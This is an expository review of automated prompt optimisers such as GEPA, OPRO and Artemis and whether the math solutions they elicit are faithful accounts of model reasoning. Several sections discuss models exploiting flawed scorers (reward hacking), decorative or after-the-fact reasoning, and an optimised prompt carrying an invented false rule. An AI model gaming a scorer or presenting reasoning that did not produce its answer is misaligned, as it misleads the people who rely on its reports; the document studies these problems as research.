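# Automated prompt optimisation and the transparency of language-model reasoning on math problems

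## How prompt optimisers work and what "transparent reasoning" can mean

Automated prompt optimisation uses a computer program to search for better instructions for a language model, which is a neural network that continues text. The text it starts from is called the prompt, and usually contains a standing instruction and the problem to solve. The wording of the instruction can change how often the model gets a problem right, but a person adjusting it by hand can try only a few versions. A prompt optimiser proposes new instructions, scores them on example tasks and keeps the best.

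On math problems, the instructions that optimisers select often call for explicit steps and checks, and the resulting solutions look more transparent than a number alone. The added text may show how the model reached its answer, help a reader find an error, or do neither. Which it does depends partly on what the optimiser measures and partly on what "transparent" means.

Optimisers also work on agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt. An agentic language model consists of a model and a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools for it and tracks its progress through a task. An optimiser can rewrite any instruction in the harness. The math experiments described below, however, use a single model that receives one problem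 and returns one reply.

That reply usually includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before or alongside its answer. This text can greatly affect accuracy. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a fairly small model to give only the final number, and it scored 5.2% on school word problems. The same model scored 20.6% when trained to write out the solution first.

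Newer reasoning models do much of this writing out of the user's sight. Hidden reasoning is the working such a model writes before it replies, and the visible solution is the explanation it then shows the user. Their lengths can differ greatly. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) describes two competition problems on which Anthropic's Sonnet model returned little more than a final answer, while the provider billed 755 and 1,627 tokens (word fragments) of output. Users cannot turn off hidden reasoning in another model, Claude Fable 5, and Moon's request to disable it returned an error. A model prompted to show its steps may therefore do its actual reasoning in hidden text.

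### The search for a better prompt

Write $p$ for the prompt, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the example problems and $a_1,\dots,a_N$ for their reference answers. The optimiser looks for

$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu\big(M(x_i;p),\,a_i\big)$$

Here $M(x_i;p)$ is everything the model $M$ writes for problem $x_i$ under prompt $p$, and the scorer $\mu$ turns this output into a number between 0 and 1. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) state the aim slightly more generally, as maximising the expected score over a distribution of tasks, with a cap on the number of runs the optimiser may use. Their optimiser, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), changes only the text of the prompt, not the model's weights.

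Prompt optimisers of this kind go back to 2022, when Zhou and colleagues published APE, which had a language model draft candidate instructions and kept the ones that scored best. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which gives the model that writes new instructions the earlier ones with their scores, sorted from worst to best. On school word problems, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 34.0% with no instruction, 71.8% with the hand-written "Let's think step by step", and 80.2% with OPRO's best instruction, which began "Take a deep breath". DSPy, a framework for programs that chain several model calls, extended the search to all the prompts in such a program. Its optimiser MIPROv2 uses a statistical search to pick combinations of instructions and worked examples. GEPA (2025) uses a model that reads transcripts as well as scores. Other systems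 change parts of an agent beyond its prompt. SkillOpt (2026) edits a file of skills that the agent consults on every task, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve rewrites program code.

GEPA begins by splitting its example problems into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a validation set, on which it compares prompts. It scores the seed prompt, the instruction from which the search starts, on every validation problem. Then it repeats this loop:

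1. **Choose a parent.** For each validation problem, GEPA notes which prompts in its pool have the best score so far. It drops any prompt that another one matches everywhere and beats somewhere. From the rest it draws one at random, favouring prompts that lead on many problems.
2. **Run a small batch.** The model attempts a handful of feedback problems under the parent prompt (three in the original experiments). GEPA records the inputs, the reasoning and the outputs, along with the score and any written feedback from the scorer.
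3. **Rewrite.** A second model, the reflection model, receives the parent prompt and these records and proposes a new prompt. Its own instructions tell it to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task and any strategy that seems to generalise.
4. **Test cheaply.** The model attempts the same small batch under the new prompt. If the average score has not risen, GEPA throws the proposal away.
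5. **Validate.** GEPA scores a surviving proposal on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Its rule for choosing parents is meant to keep the search from getting stuck. A prompt that is mediocre on average may be the only one that solves a particular problem, and its descendants may combine its strategy with others. In a comparison on four tasks outside mathematics, Agrawal and colleagues found that always rewriting the current best prompt gained 6.05 points on average over the unoptimised system, while GEPA's rule gained 12.44.

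A real search can be short. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on competition problems with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, starting from a one-line instruction to solve the problem and put the answer in a box. The search took 445 scored runs and about six hours. The seed prompt scored 0.859 on validation. The first accepted rewrite scored 0.8675, and a rewrite of that one scored 0.9185 and won. A third scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it did better on some individual problems. Two more proposals failed on the small batch.

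The validation score overstates how good the winning candidate is, because the optimiser chose that candidate for doing well on the same problems. Giummarra and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of the effect. If $k$ candidates are no better than the seed, the best of them will still appear to gain about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}/\sqrt{n}$ on $n$ problems, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the score differences from problem to problem. For their run of SkillOpt, with 20 candidates and 50 problems, the formula gives 8.3 percentage points. SkillOpt's apparent gain was 6 points, and it shrank to 0.4 on held-out problems, which the optimiser had never used. GEPA's gain did carry over, with accuracy on 250 held-out problems rising from 85.2% to 90.8%.

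### The benchmarks and how they are marked

Research in this field often uses four collections of problems. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. An answer is marked correct if the model's final number matches the reference.

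MATH-500 is harder. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes its 500 problems as a random sample from MATH, a larger set of competition problems, and *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) lists seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. An answer may be a fraction, a multiple of π, a vector or a lettered option, so the scorer first has to convert it to a standard form. Giummarra and colleagues take the last boxed expression in the reply, standardise its notation and look for an exact match, with a small numerical tolerance as a fallback. This process is imperfect, and their scorer marked 106 as wrong where the key had 106°.

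The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-problem contest for strong high-school students. According to the UK government's *AIME 2026* evaluation page, two sittings a year give 30 problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Whole-number answers are easy to mark. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, a simple program extracts the boxed number and checks whether it equals the official answer.

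*MathOdyssey* (Fang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) contains 387 original problems, 38% of them at olympiad level, 36% from high school and 26% from university. In one university problem, $f'(1)=2$ and $f'(0)=-1$, and the model must find the limit of $\frac{f(2x^2+x-3)-f(0)}{x-1}$ as $x$ approaches 1, which is −5. Nearly two thirds of the problems have open answers, so Fang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's answer was equivalent to the reference, scoring it 1 if so and 0 if not.

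The strongest current models can solve nearly all AIME problems. In July 2026 Moon gave the 30 problems of AIME 2026 to Claude Fable 5, which solved all of them, and to GPT-5.6 Terra, which solved 28. Models whose weights anyone can download do as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 99.2% for GLM 5.2 and 97.7% for Beam. The testing firm Vals AI (2026) has archived its AIME benchmark, where the top score in April was 98.13%. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how their platform MathArena replaced its competition problems with questions from new research papers, on which the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scores 80.6%.

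Models reached high scores on GSM8K and MATH earlier. In 2024, Fang and colleagues cited GPT-4 scores above 90% on GSM8K and 80% on MATH, and a model that solves every AIME problem presumably has little room to improve on either. The best score in the MathOdyssey paper, 55.8% for a specialised version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, predates reasoning models, so it doesn't indicate how well current ones perform.

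This matters for prompt optimisation because an optimiser needs room for improvement, and the published math experiments use models that still make mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues searched for prompts using 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested them on AIME 2025, where GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 49.3% to 59.3% and that of the small open model Qwen3 8B from 27.3% to 32.0%. Giummarra and colleagues ran a heavily compressed DeepSeek model on a laptop. It is still unknown whether their findings hold for the strongest models.

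### What the score leaves out

For all four benchmarks the usual scorer has the same form. Let $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ be the final answer in an output $y$. Then

$$\mu(y,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) \text{ is equivalent to } a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two outputs with the same final answer get the same score, regardless of the steps before it. A careful derivation scores the same as one whose errors happen to cancel, or as an answer with no steps at all. The objective does not reward steps for being correct or for accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

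The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes an evaluation in which the prompt encourages intermediate reasoning but only the final answer is marked. When Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, they warned that some solutions would reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and would still be labelled correct. Marking by final answer also affects which problems get into a benchmark. The set of 33 contest problems in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, leaves out those that call for a proof.

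Even with better technology, marking still mostly checks only the final answer. In August 2026 MathArena replaced its answer-matching program with a language model that judges whether two answers are equivalent. The new judge agrees with the true label on 99.65% of responses, but it still compares only final answers. Formal proofs are the exception, because on one of MathArena's benchmarks models write proofs in the language Lean and a program verifies every step.

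Some of GEPA's results show that a score can change greatly for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues ran the search in reverse to find a harmless-seeming prompt that would lower the score. The prompt they found mixes trivia about honey and the Nile into the instructions, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of a number.

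Gains can come about in a similar way. Giummarra and colleagues examined the 18 held-out problems that DeepSeek got wrong with the seed prompt and right with the optimised one, which told it to print only the boxed answer. With the seed prompt, DeepSeek had reached its output limit before answering 12 of the problems, and had given the right value for the other 6 in a form the scorer did not recognise. The researchers found no case in which the new prompt had corrected a demonstrable reasoning error. Their second model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained 7.6 points. Timeouts do not explain that gain, but the records do not show whether the model's reasoning improved.

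Written steps can still affect the optimisation when only the final answer is scored. In GEPA, the reflection model reads the written reasoning, so a visible mistake can lead to a useful rewrite of the prompt, although GEPA keeps or discards that rewrite based only on the score. If a model needs to write out its steps to get the right answer, a prompt that produces better steps will also tend to score higher. This pressure on the steps is indirect and stops once the answer is right. An optimiser could also score the steps themselves, but this is not the usual practice.

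### Five properties of a written solution

People who call a solution transparent may mean any of several properties, and even on a very easy problem a solution can have some of them without the others. A class has 24 pencils, 16 more arrive, and the teacher shares them all equally among 8 children. How many does each child get? The answer is 5.

The four solutions in this table are invented examples, not model outputs. The last column specifies what produced each answer, which a reader would not normally know.

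| Constructed solution | Text | What produced the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24 + 16 = 40. 40 ÷ 8 = 5. Answer: 5. | The model added, then divided. |
| Long | There are 24 pencils and 16 more arrive, so there are 24 + 16 = 40. Check: 40 − 16 = 24, which is correct. We share 40 pencils among 8 children, so 40 ÷ 8 = 5. Check: 8 × 5 = 40, which is correct. Each child gets 5 pencils. Answer: 5. | The model added, then divided. The checks had no effect. |
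| Wrong step | 24 + 16 = 42. 40 ÷ 8 = 5. Answer: 5. | The model added correctly, then miswrote the sum. |
| After the fact | 24 + 16 = 40. 40 ÷ 8 = 5. Answer: 5. | The model saw the 5 in an answer key, then wrote steps that lead to it. |

All four get full marks from a scorer that reads only the final answer.

*Length* is the amount of text. The long solution contains four calculations and the short one contains two. Length is trivial to measure, so it is tempting to use it as a stand-in for the other properties.

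*Step correctness* is whether each written step is mathematically valid, regardless of its role in producing the answer. A reader can judge this from the problem and the text alone. The solution containing 42 fails, and the others pass, including the one written to fit the answer key.

*Checkability* is how easily a reader or a program can find an error in the written solution. A wrong solution can be highly checkable, since anyone with a calculator can catch an error like 24 + 16 = 42. A bare "5" is correct but hard to check, because the reader has to solve the problem again. Extra length can make checking easier or harder. The long solution has twice as many calculations to check, but if it had given the sum as 42, a subtraction check that was actually carried out would have exposed the error.

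*Plausibility* is how convincing a reader finds the written reasoning, whether or not it reflects what the model did. It depends on the audience, so measuring it requires readers. Many readers would probably trust the long solution most because it contains two statements that the work has been checked. In the example, those checks are decorative steps, which means they have almost no effect on the answer.

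*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The short solution is faithful and the after-the-fact solution is not, but their text is identical, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by reading. The researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing the key to 6 and checking whether the model now produces reasoning that leads to 6, or by removing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

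Faithfulness does not guarantee correctness either. Suppose a model really did compute 24 + 16 as 42, divided by 8 to get 5.25, rounded down to 5 and wrote all of this out. The written reasoning would be faithful but wrong, and arguably more useful for finding the model's faults than a tidy derivation composed afterwards.

Reasoning models often reach an answer in their hidden reasoning before they begin the visible solution, so a solution can be written after the fact even when the model has no answer key. The visible solution can still be faithful if it retells the working that led to the answer, but it can also present a neater route that the model never took. The hidden reasoning is also text, and it may not reflect the computation inside the network.

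## Three views of what optimised instructions do to reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether an optimised prompt makes a model's reasoning more transparent. One view, which may be called the transparency view, is that optimised instructions make the model lay out its work where people can inspect it. The added-text view is that the instructions make the model write more without changing how it reaches its answers. The scorer view is that they produce whatever behaviour raises the score, which is sometimes more explanation and sometimes less. Most papers argue for only part of one view, and some contain evidence for a different one.

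### The transparency view

The argument starts from the difference between a typical seed prompt and the prompt that replaces it.

1. Optimisers replace vague requests with explicit procedures.
2. A model that receives an explicit procedure follows it and writes out the work.
3. Readers can inspect written work, both for the method and for errors.
4. So optimised instructions make the model's reasoning more transparent.

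There is good evidence that optimisers write procedures into prompts. *Evolving Excellence* (2025) describes Artemis, a platform that optimises agents. The original prompt for one programming-contest agent was a request for an efficient solution that considered edge cases. Artemis's version contained instructions to break the problem into parts, identify the type of algorithm, list the edge cases and test the program on sample inputs. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, saw a similar change when they ran a variant of GEPA on science questions and formal algebra proofs. During the search, the prompts shifted from describing the task towards advising the model on how to do it. They also grew longer and came to include specialist methods such as Eisenstein's criterion, a test that shows certain polynomials cannot be factored.

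In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split model responses into short units and labelled each one by type, such as calculation, logical reasoning or verification. On math problems, optimised prompts produced more calculation and logical reasoning than random prompts did. Across tasks, fewer units fell outside the categories, which the researchers took as a sign of "more structured and interpretable model behavior".

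This states the transparency view directly, but it supports less of the argument than it seems to. The optimised prompts were typically shorter than the random ones, and they helped partly by leaving out distractions such as an instruction to answer like Shakespeare. "Interpretable" here means that the units of text fit recognisable categories. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the models used those units to reach their answers, and they leave open why the patterns improve performance.

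A defender of the view could reply that an optimiser keeps a rewrite only if the score goes up, so the instructions it keeps have presumably changed something the model does. But the optimiser accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, so it can keep useless instructions along with useful ones.

A model can also follow a procedure without displaying it. One hand-written prompt that Pandey and colleagues used for comparison tells the model to think step by step but output only the finished proof. An optimised prompt could do the same, and the reply would then show none of the procedure.

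Another version of the transparency view looks for the explanation in the prompt instead of the solution. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, contrast knowledge that training stores in a model's weights, which are billions of opaque numbers, with knowledge that sits in its prompt. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. If an optimiser can change only the prompt, anything it learns about the task has to go into the prompt.
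2. Optimisers that use a language model to write prompts produce ordinary language.
3. People can read and edit ordinary language.
4. So an optimised prompt is a readable record of what the optimiser learned, even if the model's chain of thought is unfaithful.

A prompt has two advantages over a chain of thought for inspection. It contains the rules for every problem, including rules that rarely apply, whereas a chain of thought covers only one problem. A reviewer who finds a bad rule in a prompt can also delete it. Biddulph and Carroll base their case on experiments in which they rewarded models for exploiting flawed scorers. Pandey and colleagues likewise call prompt optimisation "a tool for model interpretability", arguing that the winning instructions show which reasoning structures a model prefers.

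Biddulph and Carroll concede that a prompt can cause a behaviour without describing it, and that it may omit things the model already did. They also studied only exploits that don't require written reasoning. When an exploit does require it, they expect the prompt to be about as easy to interpret as the chain of thought. This limits what their argument can show about hard math problems, which models often cannot solve without written reasoning.

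GEPA's design relies on a related assumption. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the written record of a run gives "visibility" into the underlying reasoning and lets practitioners trace an error to a specific decision. The optimiser can tolerate some cases where the assumption is false because it discards any rewrite that does not raise the score, but a person who reads the record to find out why a model gave a particular answer has no such safeguard.

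### The added-text view

On this view, the premise that readers can inspect written work is true but beside the point, because the text may have little to do with the answer. The main source is Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. The argument can be put this way:

1. Written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer only if the answer depends on that reasoning.
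2. Many models write steps on which their answers do not depend.
3. Whether a model's answers depend on its steps is mainly a matter of how developers trained it.
4. A prompt optimiser leaves the weights as they are, so a request for explanation changes what the model writes and not how it reaches answers.
5. So optimised instructions that ask for steps, reasons or checks add text without adding faithfulness.

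Basu and Chakraborty test whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning by deleting one sentence, or step, at a time. Step necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They also show the model each step alone, and step sufficiency is the share of steps that still yield the same answer.

They sort the results into three modes. In genuine reasoning, writing out steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In decoration, neither is true. In scaffolding, writing out steps greatly improves accuracy, but the model gives the same answer when any one step is missing. Scaffolding is a problem for the argument from selection because the gain in accuracy would justify keeping a prompt that produced it, but a reader who thought the model reached its answer through the individual steps could still be mistaken.

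Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, support the claim that many steps are decorative, with evidence from math benchmarks. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They test each step with the earlier steps intact and again with those steps altered too, because a step that seems unnecessary may only be repeating information found elsewhere. Many steps, including some in which the model checked its own work, had almost no effect in either test, so a prompt that asks for checks may produce checks that don't affect the answer.

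The premise about training is the weakest part of the argument. Basu and Chakraborty report that models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks depend on their steps much more than other models do. But one of their main contrasts is Grok-4, whose developer has not said whether it trained the model this way. They classified it as lacking such training because of how it behaved, which makes the comparison partly circular. They also cite Han and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness. In their data, some models depend on their steps in one task and ignore them in another, so faithfulness cannot depend on the model alone.

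Zhao and colleagues also found that they could make a model use a written check it would otherwise have ignored by adjusting its internal activations. The text stayed the same, which supports the claim that text alone does not settle whether a model uses it. But the weights also stayed the same, so training had not fixed whether the model would use the check. A prompt also changes a model's activations, so in principle the right one might have a similar effect.

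Basu and Chakraborty tried changing the prompt on a task where a model judged whether a text was positive or negative. When they asked the model to justify each step, it wrote more but depended on its steps hardly more than before. Another prompt made the model somewhat more dependent on its steps but less accurate. They conclude that "Faithfulness cannot be prompted into existence", though their detailed claim is more modest. They accept that the choice of prompt affects how faithfully a model uses its reasoning, but deny that either prompt turned a model whose steps were decorative into one that genuinely relied on them. Because a person wrote the prompts and the task was not math, applying their conclusion to optimised prompts on math problems is an inference.

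### The scorer view

The remaining argument is about the optimiser's incentives and needs no assumption about how models reason.

1. A prompt optimiser keeps the prompts that score best.
2. A scorer responds to some features of the output and ignores the rest. On math problems it usually reads only the final answer.
3. Explanation therefore helps a prompt win only if it affects the features that count.
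4. So optimisation adds explanation where that raises the score, removes it where it lowers the score, and changes its format where the format matters.

Giummarra and colleagues come closest to stating this view. After auditing the answers that changed under GEPA's winning prompt for DeepSeek, they called the prompt "a study in metric alignment rather than mathematical insight". They distinguish between improvements from getting the mathematics right, from putting an answer into a form the scorer accepts, and from finishing before the system cuts the model off. A prompt that tells a model to print only its answer can help with form and completion while removing the explanation.

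The same optimiser and scorer produced a different prompt for the other model, Qwen. It too required a boxed answer, but it also required verification. A scorer alone evidently does not determine the wording of the winning prompt.

*Evolving Excellence* shows the clearest effect of changing the optimisation target. Its platform, which wrote an elaborate procedure for the programming agent, also optimised a math agent, this time mainly for cost. The new prompts and settings substantially reduced the amount of text, with a small loss of accuracy. Part of the saving came from limits that made the agent give up on the most expensive problems, so its explanations may not have become shorter in general.

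The study by Zhang and colleagues also fits the scorer view. Their scorer gave half its weight to average accuracy and the rest to similar accuracy across languages, identical answers to the same question in different languages, and responses of similar length. An optimiser with that target might well select prompts that lead to orderly, uniform working. The "more structured" behaviour could therefore come from this particular scorer, and an optimiser that counted only correct answers might not produce it.

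If extra instructions hurt performance on math, the scorer view implies that an optimiser should tend to drop them. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined the logs of three optimisers. They had a language model rate successive prompts for features such as clarity, complexity and encouragement to self-monitor, then compared changes in those features with changes in accuracy. Edits that made a prompt more complex, or added instructions about how to reason, tended to go with lower accuracy on math. But encouraging the model to monitor itself went with higher accuracy on tasks that require following a sequence of operations.

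Gong and Wen treat the math result as exploratory. The models already solved nearly all the math problems, which left more room for accuracy to fall than to rise. Optimisers may also add instructions about reasoning after a prompt has started to fail, in which case the instructions would result from the failure rather than cause it.

The scorer view has two weaknesses. Optimisers choose between instructions using small samples, so their choices can reflect chance features of the sample instead of the score users care about. In one run on a question-answering benchmark, SkillOpt accepted an edit that added an instruction to include qualifying phrases. The edit scored slightly better on the questions used for selection, but it led to longer answers and a lower score on held-out questions. The view is also hard to refute if it is only the claim that explanation may grow, shrink or change format.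 It needs a prediction made in advance, for example that changing the scorer while keeping the model, seed prompt and problems fixed will change how much the model explains.

### Which claims are compatible

Several of these claims can be true together. Biddulph and Carroll's argument does not require a faithful chain of thought, so a prompt could accurately record an optimiser's strategy even if the solutions it produced were full of decorative steps. Under the added-text view, those steps do not show how the model found its answer, but they could still be correct and easy to check, and they might help a teacher find a mistake.

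The scorer view is also consistent with optimisers often writing detailed procedures, since some models need to write out their steps to get the right answer. It differs from the transparency view on whether this tendency is general or depends on the task and the score.

The transparency and added-text views disagree most over faithfulness, which is how well a model's written steps account for the way it reached its answer. If optimised instructions make the steps more faithful, the added-text view is wrong. If they only make the steps more orderly, the transparency view is right that the text becomes clearer but wrong that it reveals more of the model's reasoning.

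### The disputed questions

The three views part on six questions:

1. Does optimisation add explanation at all? The transparency view needs it to do so fairly reliably, while the scorer view predicts that the result will vary with the score.
2. Is the prompt itself informative? Biddulph and Carroll think it usually records what the optimiser learned. On the scorer view, much of that may concern answer formats, and some instructions may have no effect.
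3. Does the model use the steps and checks it writes? The transparency view assumes so when it treats a solution as an account of the model's reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty and Zhao and colleagues find that often it does not.
4. Can a change of prompt make the model use them more? The added-text view says no, or not by much, but its evidence comes from prompts that no optimiser wrote.
5. Does longer work help a reader find errors? This could be so even if the steps are decorative, though extra text also gives the reader more to check.
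6. Can an optimiser improve faithfulness if faithfulness is part of the score? The scorer view leaves room for this. Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model during training when deleting a step changes its answer, but that method changes the weights. On their account, a prompt optimiser with the same target would have much less to work with.

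## What optimisers write when they are scored on math answers

Optimisers scored on correct answers to math problems have raised accuracy with opposite instructions. One winning prompt requires a model to write out and check every calculation, while another forbids it to print anything except the answer.

Prompt length, the amount of instruction a model receives, is easy to confuse with output length, the amount it writes in reply. A prompt can grow to a full page and still require a one-line answer.

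### Prompts that ask for more working

The clearest case of an optimiser adding explanation comes from *Evolving Excellence*, the study of the Artemis platform. One of its agents, MathTales-Teacher, uses Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to solve primary-school problems. Its worked solutions become the basis for stories that teach children mathematics. The researchers had noticed that the agent sometimes got stuck in a loop because it failed to choose the right next action, and that the model sometimes gave wrong calculations with confidence.

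The original prompt already asked for a step-by-step solution, in the simplest way possible, with a single number as the answer. Artemis kept that idea and made it far more detailed. The new prompt tells the model to:

- write out each arithmetic operation with the exact numbers;
- add a "Check" line to verify each operation before moving on;
- split a complex problem into smaller ones and solve them in order;
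- skip no computational step;
- finish with a line labelled "Answer".

The prompt gives "Check: 24 + 16 = 40" as an example of a check. This repeats the sum, whereas subtracting 16 from 40 would have tested it. A model could follow the example by copying its previous line. The researchers did not test whether the checks affected any answer.

The search was small, with two generations and a population of three. Artemis compared candidates on 50 problems from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The researchers then ran the original and the winner three times each on a larger set of 300. Most of the gain carried over to the larger set, where accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.81 and the share of problems the agent completed rose from 0.796 to 0.917.

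The researchers credit the explicit checks and the breaking down of problems. However, they did not run a version without the checks, and Artemis optimised a configuration file with five prompts, one for each action the agent can take, so other changes may have contributed. The new prompt clearly calls for more working, but the researchers did not measure how much the agent wrote or whether the written steps were correct or faithful.

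Other optimisers add emphasis without adding a procedure. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GPO, whose design borrows from the way developers train neural networks. At each step, a language model receives a few example problems and some earlier prompts with their scores, chosen for their similarity to the current prompt. It writes eight new candidates, and GPO keeps the best. GPO also limits how many words may change at each step and tightens the limit as the search goes on, much as a training program takes smaller steps near the end.

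On GSM8K, the search began with "Let's think step by step". The next two prompts were "Plan your steps carefully" and "Strategize your approach meticulously". By the fifth step, the prompt called for planning every aspect of the approach, with attention to "even the most minuscule details". By the twelfth, it had grown from 5 words to 34 and set the goal of "achieving exceptional results and excelling". The accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat, an early open model, rose from 24.00% to 28.33%, or 13 more correct answers on 300 test problems. The final prompt also outperformed the original on two other collections of math problems, by 4.3 and 5.1 points, so the gain was probably not specific to the problems used in the search.

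Tang and colleagues present this sequence under the heading of interpretability, arguing that later prompts contain more information about the task and finer hints. That fits their word-sorting task, where the prompt became a precise description of alphabetical order, but not the math prompts, which contain no arithmetic, answer format or method. A reader learns from the math prompts only that more emphatic wording scored better in this search.

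The difference may come from the information each optimiser receives. GPO works from prompts and scores, without a record of how a solution went wrong. Artemis uses the logs of the agent's runs, and GEPA's reflection model reads full transcripts, so both can respond to particular failures. More information did not always help, though. When Tang and colleagues added a written analysis of wrong answers, scores on four general reasoning tasks fell slightly, at least with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the optimising models.

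### Prompts that ask for less

Artemis wrote nearly the opposite instruction for the math agent that the researchers optimised mainly for cost. They built this agent with CrewAI, a framework for systems of cooperating agents, and tested it on MathOdyssey. One model call solves the problem and a second marks the result against the answer key. The solver's original instructions casually described it as "pretty good at math" and said it should try to research the problem. The optimised version is longer, but it tells the solver to give only the final answer with "minimal essential working steps" and to leave out introductions, reflections and explanatory text that do not contribute directly to the solution.

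Over ten runs of 30 problems, average token use per problem fell from 12,033 to 7,330, while accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.76. The researchers also ran the optimised agent six times on 50 problems, where it used an average of 7,590 tokens per problem and scored 0.78. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant in the first comparison but not in the second.

These counts include everything that both model calls read and wrote, so they do not measure the length of the explanation directly. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to shorter output. Some of it came from problems that the agent abandoned, but the median count per problem also fell, by 33.2%, and abandoning a few extreme cases would barely change the median. The agent therefore probably wrote less on ordinary problems too. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because Artemis rewrote the marking agent's prompt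 as well, so the two versions may not have been marked in quite the same way.

The two Artemis agents differ in their problems, starting prompts and design as well as in the optimisation target, so comparing them does not isolate the target's effect. They do show that the same optimiser can either add or remove explanation.

Optimisers can also remove explanations from answers when nobody is trying to save money. In the MATH-500 experiments by Giummarra and colleagues, the GEPA prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash required the model to reason step by step "internally", verify its computation and print only the boxed answer. Much of the rest of the prompt concerns notation, such as writing 12π instead of 37.7 and putting the letter of a multiple-choice option in parentheses. It also includes a short list of reminders on topics such as cylindrical coordinates and the area of a trapezium.

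As exact match on the 250 held-out problems rose from 0.852 to 0.908, output length, including hidden reasoning, fell from a mean of 1,104 tokens to 727 and from a median of 515 to 263. The visible solution shrank more, because a model that follows the prompt outputs only a single expression outside its hidden reasoning.

The prompt also includes a false warning that any explanatory text "will be considered incorrect". The scorer actually ignores text around the box. The reflection model apparently invented the rule, and GEPA kept it because the prompt as a whole scored well.

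Nor was the number that GEPA tried to raise a pure measure of accuracy. For MATH-500 it comes to

$$s = 0.65\,c + 0.20\,f + 0.15\,r$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct, $f$ is 1 if the reply contains a readable boxed answer, and $r$ is 1 if the request returns without an error. A reply that runs out of tokens before giving an answer earns 0.15, a wrong answer in a box earns 0.35, and a right one earns 1. The optimiser therefore had a direct incentive to get the model to finish and use a box, even when the mathematics was wrong.

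Prompts that asked DeepSeek for visible working did less well on the same problems. A hand-written prompt with instructions to reason step by step and show the key passages scored 0.872. SkillOpt's skill file, which included instructions to work "one transformation per line" and check the answer against the problem's constraints, scored 0.856. The file also contained facts from particular training problems, including an identity about the corners of an octahedron, which would rarely help on new problems. The prompts differ in too many ways to show that hiding steps improves accuracy, but the largest gain did not come from asking for visible steps.

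### Where the extra correct answers come from

The MathTales figures allow a rough separation of better mathematics from a higher completion rate. If an unfinished problem counts as wrong, accuracy is the completion rate multiplied by accuracy on completed problems:

$$0.59 = 0.796 \times 0.741, \qquad 0.81 = 0.917 \times 0.883$$

If the agent had completed more problems but solved them at its old rate, accuracy would have reached $0.917 \times 0.741 = 0.680$, so completion would explain 9 of the 22 percentage points. If the agent had answered every additional completed problem correctly, completion would explain 12.1 points. This assumes that the agent still finished every problem it had finished before, which we cannot check from the published averages.

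On that assumption, at least 10 points came from better results on problems the agent could already finish. More careful arithmetic is a plausible cause, although the labelled answer line may also have helped. Qwen2.5-7B has no hidden reasoning, so any working it does in words has to appear in its output. DeepSeek V4 Flash can work through a problem before it starts its visible reply, so it can still do the working when the reply leaves out the steps. This may be why detailed steps won in one experiment and a bare answer won in the other.

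Giummarra and colleagues' audit of DeepSeek's answers covered the 18 problems the model newly got right when the prompt changed, as well as those it newly got wrong. The model was right with both prompts on 209 problems and wrong with both on 19.

| Change from seed prompt to optimised prompt | Problems | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 12 | The seed prompt had led to no readable boxed answer |
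| Wrong to right | 6 | The earlier answer was equivalent but in a different form |
| Right to wrong | 3 | The new answer was missing or cut off |
| Right to wrong | 1 | The new answer had a different, incorrect value |

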